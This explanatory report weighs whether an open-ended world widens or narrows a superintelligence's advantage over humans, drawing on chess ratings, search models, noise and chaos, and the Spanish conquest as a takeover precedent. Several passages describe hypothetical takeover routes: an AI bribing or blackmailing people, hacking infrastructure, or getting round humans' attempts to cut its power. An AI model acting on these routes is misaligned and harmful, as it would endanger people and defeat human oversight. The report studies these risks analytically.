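# Whether an open-ended real world widens or narrows a superintelligence's advantage over humans

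## The question and the two answers given to it

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, and large groups of human experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes economic, scientific and military abilities in its definition. No such system exists, but people disagree about how large its advantage over humans would be, partly because they disagree about how the setting would affect it. Computers already beat every human at chess, a game whose rules fit on a page. The real world offers far more possible actions, but finding out whether they worked is slower and more expensive. One answer, the widening reading, is that this openness increases a superintelligence's advantage over humans. The narrowing reading is that the slow and noisy results that come with openness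 reduce it.

### Why chess is easy to call

Someone who barely plays chess can predict that Stockfish, the leading chess program, will beat a human, but not which moves it will play. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a group of short pages on this subject in 2015 for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. The gap in skill therefore explains both why a weaker player can't predict the moves and why they can be confident about the result.

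Chess players measure that gap with Elo ratings of playing strength. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a draw counts as half. A lead of 70 points gives 0.60, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a comic story about a small-town chess club, a local player gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master rated at least 2400. He would need a rating of about 2330 for that, and his is far lower. Ratings can predict scores this way because chess results are mostly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will probably beat C. The Master adds that chess is a small enough universe for one player to be simply better than another, which he would not claim of life in general.

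Chess is too large to search completely, so none of this depends on a complete search. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calculates in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that about 30 possible moves at each turn, over about 60 turns, make some 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Chess programs ignore nearly all of them. It helps the programs that the rules never change, both sides see the whole board, and every game ends in an undisputed result.

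That last property concerns feedback, the information an agent receives about how well an action worked. Feedback varies in speed and clarity. In board games it is fast, clear and easy to get, so a program can play itself repeatedly and learn from each result. MIRI recounts that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, went from no knowledge of the game to playing far better than any human in three days.

### When the contest moves into the world

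An agent's action space is the set of actions open to it in a given situation. In tic-tac-toe, it never holds more than nine moves, and a human can learn to play perfectly, so a superintelligence can do no better than draw against such a player.

Yudkowsky adds that the human can count on a draw in this example only while the machine has no way of acting outside the game. As he points out on Arbital, every game and every computer sits inside the real world. If the machine can switch its own transistors so that they work as a radio, get onto the Internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face, then it always had more than nine possible actions, and the human miscounted them.

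He treats chess the same way. A player at a real table can choose moves that exploit the opponent's blind spots. The player can also annoy, bribe or drug the opponent, swap pieces while nobody is looking, pay off the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Or the player can leave the game unfinished and get what winning would have brought in some other way.

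Yudkowsky's word for settings of this kind is "rich". A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions:

- its search space is too large and irregular for humans to search for all the best strategies;
- its known rules do not let humans easily prove that some event cannot happen or that some goal is out of reach.

Chess as a set of abstract rules clearly meets the size condition. It meets the other condition much less well, because its rules permit firm proofs, such as that a lone king can never deliver checkmate, however clever the player. Yudkowsky orders domains from narrow to rich as abstract tic-tac-toe, abstract chess, abstract Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe between two physical players ranks above abstract Go because the physical game can involve someone like the bystander.

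Cognitive uncontainability is the related condition in which humans cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds. In its strong form, which belongs with the theory of search, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Greater intelligence is the classic cause, but Yudkowsky allows that an agent less competent than a human overall may still surprise people, because it searches a part of a rich domain that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing strange things fit this description.

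### The widening reading

Yudkowsky argued in 2015 that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or might for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are entangled with many other things. Since "almost all" and "might" are vague, he restated the thesis with a number, saying that humans should give at least a one-in-three probability that any given superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable. He exempts only machines whose options are about as simple as reporting whether a statement has a proof in standard set theory. This probability concerns what humans can foresee and does not yet settle who would win.

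Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take that further step in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue by analogy with chess that people can be sure a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing its strategy or the technologies it would invent, just as they can be sure Stockfish will beat any human without knowing its moves. They call the details of the future "hard calls" and the outcome an "easy call". The openness of the world is part of why they find the call easy. A machine on the Internet could pay people, blackmail them, break into the systems that run infrastructure, and later work through robots. A defender would have to guard all of these routes and others that no human has thought of.

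They expect the same in the laboratory. On how long a superintelligence would need to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design life forms to order, they write that "our best wild guess is that it wouldn't take a week". Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", also addresses the objection that a superintelligence might need a long time to build a decisive technological lead, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

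MIRI's account of planning suggests why surprises might favour the smarter side. In a large world that keeps upsetting plans, long projects succeed through persistence and a general skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. Stockfish has a narrow version of this skill, since it finds a new plan as soon as its current one is blocked. On this view, a messy environment rewards an ability in which a superintelligence would be ahead.

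### The narrowing reading

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, accepts that machines may well surpass human intelligence but questions what would follow. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of the book, he calls chess "a poor model" for the real world. He argues that chess players have perfect information, which generals lack, and that the rules of chess are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. The two sides in chess also begin with equal material, so a small difference in intelligence can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would begin at a massive material disadvantage to governments and large companies.

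His main point is about experiments. Smarter people come up with better experiments to try, but even the smartest are regularly surprised by the results. Progress therefore often waits on the time and resources that real-world experience takes, and brainpower is not what is scarce. Lee finds support for this in the book he is reviewing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the details of what evolution produced, the peacock's tail for instance. Lee asks why a superintelligence should then be able to design organisms at will. (He has a separate argument that simulation cannot stand in for the missing experience, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*.)

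He also cites Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained little political power from it. Putting their ideas to use required uranium plants and intercepted messages, which governments controlled.

Heylighen reaches a similar position from the theory of search, though he stresses the number of options, whereas Lee stresses the effort of testing them. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions, and the number of possibilities in the world of objects and people has no limit. Even a computer built from every particle in the universe could not evaluate them all. Heylighen gives the example of a machine ordered to remove every obstacle to its plan. It would have to list obstacles such as hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, find a remedy for each, and check the remedies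 against one another, since metal beams keep out termites but can rust. Working agents avoid having to consider every possibility by attending only to what experience has marked as relevant.

Heylighen also argues that more thinking brings diminishing returns wherever reliable information runs out, because intelligence cannot make up for data that nobody has. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where crime is likely, but not which person will commit which crime at which moment.

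Two terms make this argument easier to test. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the outcome is partly random. Evaluation reliability is the correlation between an agent's estimates of options' values and their true values. A perfect tic-tac-toe player has an evaluation reliability of 1, while an investor choosing among start-ups has a much lower one. According to the narrowing reading, a superintelligence in the investor's place would be more reliable, but only up to a limit.

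Both camps start from the same enormous range of possible actions. Yudkowsky thinks it makes the machine's moves harder for anyone to foresee, while Heylighen thinks it makes it harder for the machine to choose them.

Isaac King, a reader of Lee's newsletter, argues in the comments under an earlier Understanding AI article that chess and the real world differ only in degree. Chess was already too large to search exhaustively, and programs mastered it anyway by discarding most lines and judging the rest by rules of thumb. Hidden information means that a planner must assign probabilities to the opponent's moves, but it doesn't prevent planning.

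### Four things that "advantage" can mean

Lee and King went on to discuss rockets, and their exchange shows how easily the two sides argue about different questions. Lee granted that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed would design a rocket much faster than people could. But he said somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI could do little to speed up those steps. King answered that a superintelligence could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough and did them quickly enough to outmaneuver humans. Both can be right, because Lee was talking about how long the work takes and King about who finishes first.

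In this dispute, "advantage" can mean at least four things. The first is the chance of winning a single contest, which an Elo difference predicts. The second, relative advantage, is broader and covers how much better or faster one party does than the other, expressed as a ratio, a difference or a chance of winning. The third, absolute pace, is how much calendar time a party needs to reach a result, whatever its rival does. The fourth is the range of goals a party can achieve at all.

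Requiring a physical experiment can narrow a machine's advantage over humans, measured as a ratio of speeds, without changing who finishes first. Suppose a human team needs 100 days of thinking to solve a design problem and a machine needs one. The machine is 100 times as fast and finishes 99 days ahead. If the problem also requires a physical experiment that takes 50 days for either of them, the humans need 150 days and the machine 51. The ratio falls from 100 to about 3, and the machine takes far longer than before, but it still finishes 99 days ahead and would win a race just as surely. If the laboratory also lets the machine make a material that calculation alone could not have produced, the range of goals it can achieve has grown as well.

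The case favors the machine by leaving out luck. If the experiment could fail at random and need repeating, the slower team would sometimes finish first.

The answer also depends on whom the superintelligence is up against. Yudkowsky and Soares set it against humanity, while Lee expects humans to have AI help, since a person can avoid losing to a chess program by running a copy of it and following its advice. He prefers to ask whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best one.

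### Indirect evidence

Because no superintelligence exists, all the evidence on this question comes from something else, and it could mislead in either direction. Chess programs are far better than humans, but only at chess, and even there not in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges and that people who have just learnt the game can read correctly. It concludes that a system can crush humans without being better at everything. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* observes that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, revealed no secret shortcut to winning and no attack without a defence, and that humans mostly still play at a strength and in a style similar to before. That may be because there was little left to find in chess, in which case we can infer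 little about biology from it.

General-purpose AI systems have the opposite problem as evidence, because they act in open settings but are not superintelligent. Heylighen cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. This result fits the view that an open-ended world narrows a superintelligence's advantage, but it fits equally well with the possibility that those agents were not yet good enough and a better one would have succeeded.

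Comparisons across settings are more informative than single results. If the same difference in skill produces a smaller lead when feedback is slower or chance plays a role, the setting is the likely cause. Chess odds games, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing, allow a controlled comparison because an experimenter can vary the starting resources without changing the players' skill.

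## Theory: when more options favour the better searcher

The widening reading rests on an argument about search, which has three steps:

1. In a small domain both sides can examine every option, so extra ability is worth nothing.
2. In a large domain neither side can examine everything, and the better searcher finds good options that the other never considers.
3. Some of those options work because of facts the weaker side does not know, so it would not recognise them as good even if somebody described them.

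The argument also needs two premises that people rarely state. One is that a larger domain contains better options as well as more of them. Physical openness alone doesn't guarantee this. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions a pebble thrown on Earth, whose gravity pulls very slightly on the Moon. Presumably no agent could identify an effect of that pull and control it, so the connection adds nothing to anyone's options. The other premise is that a searcher can tell a good option from a bad one without trying it.

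### A search with perfect judgement

A toy model, devised for this report and not taken from the literature, shows how much the first two steps could be worth. Suppose the values of the options in a domain follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so most options are middling and a few are very good or very bad. A human examines 100 options and a machine examines a million. Both see the exact value of every option they examine and pick the best. On average, the human's choice is worth 2.51 and the machine's 4.86, provided the domain contains at least a million options.

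| Options in the domain | Human's best | Machine's best | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.51 | 4.86 | 2.35 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.51 | 4.86 | 2.35 |

The two searchers are the same in every row, so the gap between them grows only because the domain does. To that extent, it is correct that an open-ended world widens the machine's advantage. But the gap stops growing at a million options, because the machine can't examine the rest either. The limitless possibilities that Heylighen observes in the real world therefore neither reduce nor increase the machine's advantage beyond that point in this model.

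The machine's returns also diminish as it examines more options. Examining ten thousand times as many options as the human gives it an expected best option 2.35 higher than the human's. A further ten-thousandfold increase, to ten billion options, would add only about 1.6. For large n, the expected best of n options grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n).

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes what he calls the "intelligence fizzle", a position he does not hold, in which cognitive work has logarithmic returns. On this view, most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy discoveries run out quickly, so an amount of cognitive work w yields a return of only log(w). An AI that reinvests this return in improving itself gets log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. If w is a million, the natural logarithm is about 13.8, and the reinvestment adds roughly 0.00001.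 If this were right, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only logarithmically more done than one.

A small gap in value can still decide a contest. If the side with the better option wins, and the two sides examine different options, the machine wins the toy contest with a probability of 1,000,000 / 1,000,100, or 99.99%. The distribution of values, as long as it is continuous, affects how far ahead the winner is but not this probability.

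The model leaves out other people. If eight billion humans each examined 100 different options and pooled what they found, their best would be worth about 7.1, well above the machine's 4.86. Yudkowsky doubts that people can pool their thinking so efficiently. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played a "World Team" over the Internet. More than 50,000 people took part, some 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its strongest individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. As Yudkowsky concedes, many voters were too weak to contribute much, so the game is little evidence of how well 5,000 experts could pool their thinking.

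How good a search is also depends on which options it examines. By one naive estimate that Yudkowsky cites, natural selection went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before it produced humans. Engineers have tried far fewer designs, yet a car outruns a cheetah. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because it can't aim for a wheel and rarely finds useful intermediate forms on the way to one. An engineer can imagine the whole design and correct it mentally. In the model's terms, the engineer examines few options but picks them from a much better part of the domain.

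### How much the best options are worth

A normal distribution makes extremely good options very rare. In some domains, a few options may be worth far more than the rest, and a Pareto distribution describes this better. In its simplest form, the probability that an option is worth more than x is x^(−α), for x ≥ 1. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more extremely valuable options. For α > 1, the expected value of the best of n options grows as n^(1/α), so if a machine examines m options and a human examines n, the machine's best option has an expected value about (m/n)^(1/α) times that of the human's.

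With α = 2, the human's best of 100 options is worth about 18 and the machine's best of a million is worth about 1,770, or 100 times as much. With α = 3, the machine's best is worth about 22 times as much. Both examine as many options as before, but the value of the best one now grows as a power of the number examined.

The opposite happens when the options' values have a ceiling. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the human's best option is worth 0.990 on average and the machine's 0.999999. The machine gains only about 0.01, however many options the domain contains. Keeping a room at a comfortable temperature is a task of this kind, because once the room is comfortable, no other action can improve on it. How much a better searcher gains therefore depends at least as much on the value of the best options as on the size of the action space.

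Yudkowsky expects high values because nobody knows all the facts that determine how good an option is. Unknown facts could make an option much better or much worse than it looks, and an agent that can tell which is which will use the good options and ignore the bad. He imagines a financial contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. It wouldn't hurt a superintelligence, which would not buy it. In the toy model, likewise, doubling the standard deviation makes the bad options worse and the good ones better, and it doubles the machine's lead from 2.35 to 4.7.

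He also concedes that this argument seems impossible to defeat, and that an undefeatable argument is insensitive to reality. He doesn't know how people in a world without such hidden returns could discover that there were none. He says his own case is meant to stand without this argument.

All of these calculations assume that a searcher can tell how good an option is without trying it. When estimates are noisy, the option that looks best is often one the searcher has overrated. Where only an experiment can reveal an option's value, laboratory time limits how many options anyone can examine.

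### Options the weaker side would not recognise

In the toy model, a human shown the machine's option would see at once that it was better. The last step of the argument is that, for some options, a human would not see this at once. This is the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, which arises when an agent bases its strategies on facts people don't know. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, discusses this idea and weaker forms of unpredictability in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

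The usual example is cooling a house. A clever person from the tenth century could suggest building it somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room, but they wouldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even if they hit on the exact blueprint by chance, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. According to Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case in their 2025 book, in which an ancient blacksmith learns how to build a refrigerator.

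Yampolskiy generalises the point about predicting Deep Blue's moves into a proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, since anyone who could would be just as intelligent. The proof works only in domains large enough for intelligence to make a difference. In a small domain such as tic-tac-toe, a child can match a superintelligence's decisions without matching its intelligence. Even in large domains, the proof shows only that people can't foresee the decisions, not that they would fail to understand them.

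The less people understand a domain, the more they should expect strategies they couldn't recognise. Human psychology is a likely place to find them, because it is complicated, much of it is poorly understood, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising. Chemistry leaves less room for them, because people know its rules precisely and know how those rules follow from the behaviour of molecules. They can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The absence of alien visitors is weak evidence that even a superintelligence will not discover a way to travel faster than light, since that absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

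The air conditioner shows that unrecognisable options exist, but it is poor evidence that higher intelligence is what finds them. People in the tenth century had much the same brains as people today. Yudkowsky himself attributes most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first to time, meaning that discoveries had to come one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. A superintelligence built now would start with all the discoveries made so far, and people disagree about how many more it could make without new experiments.

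### Whether better brains kept paying off

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that greater intelligence keeps bringing benefits in an open environment. Human ancestors lived in the real world, where feedback came very slowly, through survival and offspring. If returns to better brains had fallen steeply there, each improvement should have taken evolution much longer than the one before. He sees no sign of such a slowdown in the dates he uses, which put about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.

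He anticipates the objection that these are just three names on the fossil record and that the two intervals may not contain equal amounts of improvement. He replies that throat shapes, preserved tools, campfires and brain sizes all appear to change at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

The brain's energy use provides a better argument that more thought remained useful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy, the species can keep thinking as much as before with a smaller brain, or it can use the saved energy for more thought. If more thought had stopped being useful, hominid brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

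The mathematics of selection gives a similar result. A mutation that raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. If the advantage shrank to 0.03%, the chance would fall to 0.06% and the time would rise to about 87,500 generations. If each improvement to the brain had been worth that much less than the last, the evolution of intelligence would practically have stopped.

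Yudkowsky adds that competitors catch up when returns diminish. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world with far better poison than the rest. Only one species has full language, whereas he would expect others to have caught up if the leader had found each further step much harder.

Recent human evolution fits this pattern less well. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that the returns have levelled off over very recent evolution. The number of offspring is also an imperfect measure of what intelligence can achieve. Yudkowsky gives the example of von Neumann, who had one child.

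The strongest reply is that culture made the difference. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can tell each other what they have learned. The more that language, writing and large populations explain the Moon landing, the less individual brainpower explains it. Learning to accumulate knowledge may also have been a threshold that a species crosses only once. If so, we shouldn't expect an AI with a better brain than ours to make a second jump of that size.

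One answer Yudkowsky considers is that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly into each other's brains would still never understand linear algebra, so communication is not enough without intelligence. Another is that humans may be barely past the threshold for sharing knowledge. They explain things slowly and lose much in the process, whereas AIs could copy complete skills and make thousands of duplicates of their best thinker. The defender of culture can respond that the first 1% of knowledge-sharing may have been worth more than the other 99% would be. Yudkowsky replies that if crossing the threshold had already delivered most of the gains, it is strange that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing or speech did. But printing improved communication, not brains, so this reply supports only the case for AIs that share knowledge better than people do.

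The evolutionary record is reasonable evidence against the fizzle, since it shows that better brains kept bringing advantages for a long time in an environment nobody had simplified. It is much weaker evidence for the widening reading. No comparison group of hominids evolved in a small, closed environment, so nobody can check whether openness increased the benefits of intelligence. Yudkowsky also notes that human brains adapted largely to outwitting other humans, so some of those benefits may have come from that contest rather than from the variety of the natural world.

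### The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs

In their chapter "We'd Lose", Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would use technology that people did not know the rules allowed. Quirk quotes their historical comparison, "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns."

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who says he is no historian, examined the conquest of the Aztec Empire in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. The city rose against the Spaniards in 1520 and they fought their way out with heavy losses, but they returned and captured it in 1521.

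Guns were a small part of this. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo, who had read several histories, described firearms that took two minutes to reload and Spaniards who fought mostly with swords. Many of them swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times. He still thinks technology was important to the victory, but as an advantage the other side could survive.

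Native allies mattered more to Cortés than the book's image suggests. According to AI Impacts, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army at most. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Kokotajlo therefore describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. He credits the Spaniards with better strategy and diplomacy, and suspects these came from experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Francisco Pizarro, who later seized the Inca emperor in much the same way, could learn from Cortés's example.

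Seizing the emperor looks like an option the defenders had failed to consider. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter drew on the historian Jared Diamond to compare it to a weak kind of cognitive uncontainability. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well, and that European kings also fell for ambushes despite having plenty of written history to learn from. Either way, this was not strong uncontainability, since an Aztec adviser who heard the plan beforehand would have understood why it might work. The evidence on what the defenders thought is also poor, because much of it comes from the conquerors. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in a student history journal, that Spanish sources present the conquest as a just war and portray the native population as childlike.

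Disease is the main rival explanation. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics whom Kokotajlo credits in a later edit, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests. He observed that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas, and he attributed this to Africans' immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

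Kokotajlo answered that if disease removed 90% of the defenders' strength, a force that seemed to have beaten an empire 10,000 times its size had still beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett didn't accept that a society which loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength, since its chain of command collapses too. Kokotajlo also cited Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Barnett noted that Albuquerque took trading ports, not whole civilisations. Kokotajlo at first included the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

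Smallpox fits the argument about search poorly, however many people it killed, because nobody on the Spanish side found it by searching a large space of strategies. They carried it without understanding it, and a less capable invader with the same immunity would have carried it too. The alliances and the hostage-taking fit the argument better, because Cortés saw these options and used them while his opponents misjudged him. They show that a modest lead in knowledge and experience can overcome a huge disadvantage in numbers when the other side is divided. They do not show what a lead in intelligence would do, since nobody supposes that the Spaniards were more intelligent.

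### When both sides gain options

The same conquest raises an objection to the widening reading, because the Spaniards were divided too. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler won by allying with one Spanish faction against another. He partly credits Spanish cunning but thinks other factors mattered more, though he isn't confident what they were.

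Some local rulers in Mexico used the Spaniards for their own ends. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to bring down their enemies, the Aztecs, and were later treated better than other peoples under Spanish rule. The Spaniards' arrival had given everyone in Mexico new options. A larger action space always does this, so it could help the weaker side as much as the stronger one.

In the toy model, the human's best stays at 2.51 however large the domain becomes, because the human can still examine only 100 options. New options are available to both sides, but the human can examine a new one only by skipping an old one. The objection therefore works only if the weaker side has some way other than unaided search to reach good options.

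Help with searching would narrow the superintelligence's lead. People who can use an AI that also examines a million options face no gap, which is why Lee's question about humans advised by the second-best AI matters. Copying would also narrow the lead, because people can adopt a strategy after seeing it succeed, as the Spaniards did with cloth armour, but copying comes too late if the strategy's first use is decisive.

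The weaker side may also start with better options because it owns more, as Lee says of governments facing a rogue AI. In the normal case, owning more would cancel the machine's lead if it added 2.35 to the value of each human option. The lead stops growing at a million options, so the same addition would also cancel it in any larger domain. In the Pareto case with α = 2, cancelling the lead would require each human option to be worth 100 times as much. Owning more is therefore a much better defence where the best options are only somewhat better than the rest.

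A single option can also cancel the better searcher's lead if it decides the outcome whatever the other side does. Someone who can reliably cut the power to a machine doesn't need to search as well as it does. On the view that an open-ended world widens the machine's advantage, such an option wouldn't stay reliable, because the machine could look for ways around it.

A defender who has to guard every route is worse off when there are more of them. Suppose each route has a 99% chance of being blocked, independently of the others. An attacker with one route succeeds 1% of the time, while one who can try 100 routes succeeds 63% of the time, provided failed attempts carry no penalty and don't alert the defender. More routes favour whoever is attacking, including people trying to shut down a superintelligence that resists. They favour the superintelligence only if it finds routes that people overlook,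 or blocks people's routes more completely than people can block its own.

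## Theory: how noise and chaos limit a planner's advantage

In the toy model, the human and the machine both knew exactly what each option was worth. Outside games, people usually have to rely on estimates, and a superintelligence would too. How much this reduces its lead depends on where the errors in its estimates come from and whether it can correct them in time.

### Noise in judging options

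Suppose the human still examines 100 options and the machine a million, but each can only estimate the options' values and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose also that estimates and true values both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of r, the evaluation reliability. An option whose estimate is e standard deviations above average then has an expected true value only r × e standard deviations above average. So the expected true value of the chosen option is r times the expected highest estimate, with both measured in standard deviations above average.

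At r = 0.3, the human's choice is worth 0.75 on average and the machine's 1.46, so the gap falls from 2.35 to about 0.7. The machine's chance of picking the better option also falls, from 99.99% to about 70%, because the true values of both choices now vary by much more than the average difference between them.

The machine also overrates its choice by more than the human does. If each estimate is the true value plus a random error, then at r = 0.3 the machine's favourite appears to be worth about 16, and the human's about 8. A searcher that examines more options is more likely to find one with a large error in its favour. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. An agent that knows how reliable its estimates are can correct for this effect by shrinking each estimate towards the average. That makes its expectations realistic,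 but if all the estimates are equally reliable, their order stays the same and the agent still picks the same option.

The obvious reply is that a smarter agent would also judge more reliably.

| Human's r | Machine's r | Human's choice | Machine's choice | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.51 | 4.86 | 2.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.46 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 4.38 | 3.63 |
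| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.46 | −0.04 |

If the machine's reliability is 0.6 and the human's is 0.3, most of the original gap returns. At 0.9 against 0.3, the gap is larger than when both judged perfectly, so a domain that confuses only humans widens the machine's lead. In the last row, the machine examines ten thousand times as many options, but the human judges twice as reliably and does slightly better, so in a noisy domain better judgement can make up for much less search.

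Irreducible error limits how reliable the machine can become. If luck accounts for 84% of the variation in outcomes, no agent's judgments can correlate with outcomes above r = 0.4, and a machine at that limit has a lead of about 1.2 over a human at 0.3. The view that an open-ended world narrows the machine's advantage holds only if humans are already fairly close to such limits.

These limits are hard to locate because outcomes that look random may be predictable to someone who knows more. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) gives the example of weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until forecasters learned from meteorological theory what to look for. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about a coin toss, which a person cannot predict but a robot with a high-speed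 camera can. Skill can also help when outcomes remain uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work the 2016 paper discusses, gave poker and warfare as examples, because the best moves reliably improve a player's chances without guaranteeing a win. They thought that predicting the price of an individual stock offered almost no such opportunity.

The figures in the table also depend on the normal distribution. If a few options are worth vastly more than the rest and the errors are modest, the best options stand out and noise does little harm. If instead the errors have extreme values, the top estimate is usually the result of a huge error, and examining more options eventually stops helping.

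### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, an initial error δ₀ reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after

t = T × log₂(Δ/δ₀).

The prediction horizon is the time before errors grow too large for a forecast to be useful. It grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1000), or about ten, doubling times. If errors double daily, a planner who could predict ten days ahead can now predict about twenty, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about ten more.

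Heninger's (2023) pinball essay applies this to a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Because the disks are curved, two balls that start slightly apart bounce off at slightly different angles and drift further apart before the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5. If the launch is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the ball is off by about 1.6 cm after six bounces. With an error the width of an atom, it is off by 2.4 cm after twelve, which is enough to miss a disk. Making the launch ten thousand times more precise only doubles the number of predictable bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out much greater precision.

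Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023) that approximate knowledge of the present does not give approximate knowledge of a chaotic future, even in a fully deterministic world. They were responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 idea that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future from the present. A task can leave little room to outperform humans because it is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. They think predicting chaotic systems is often hard in this way.

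Heninger and Johnson's main example is weather. Simulations of the atmosphere work well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the place. Forecasts appear to have improved at a linear rate. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder, which is consistent with the logarithm.

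The human brain is a more speculative example. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into differences in behaviour. If it does, a superintelligence could not predict some human reactions, and precise, long-term control over a person would be harder.

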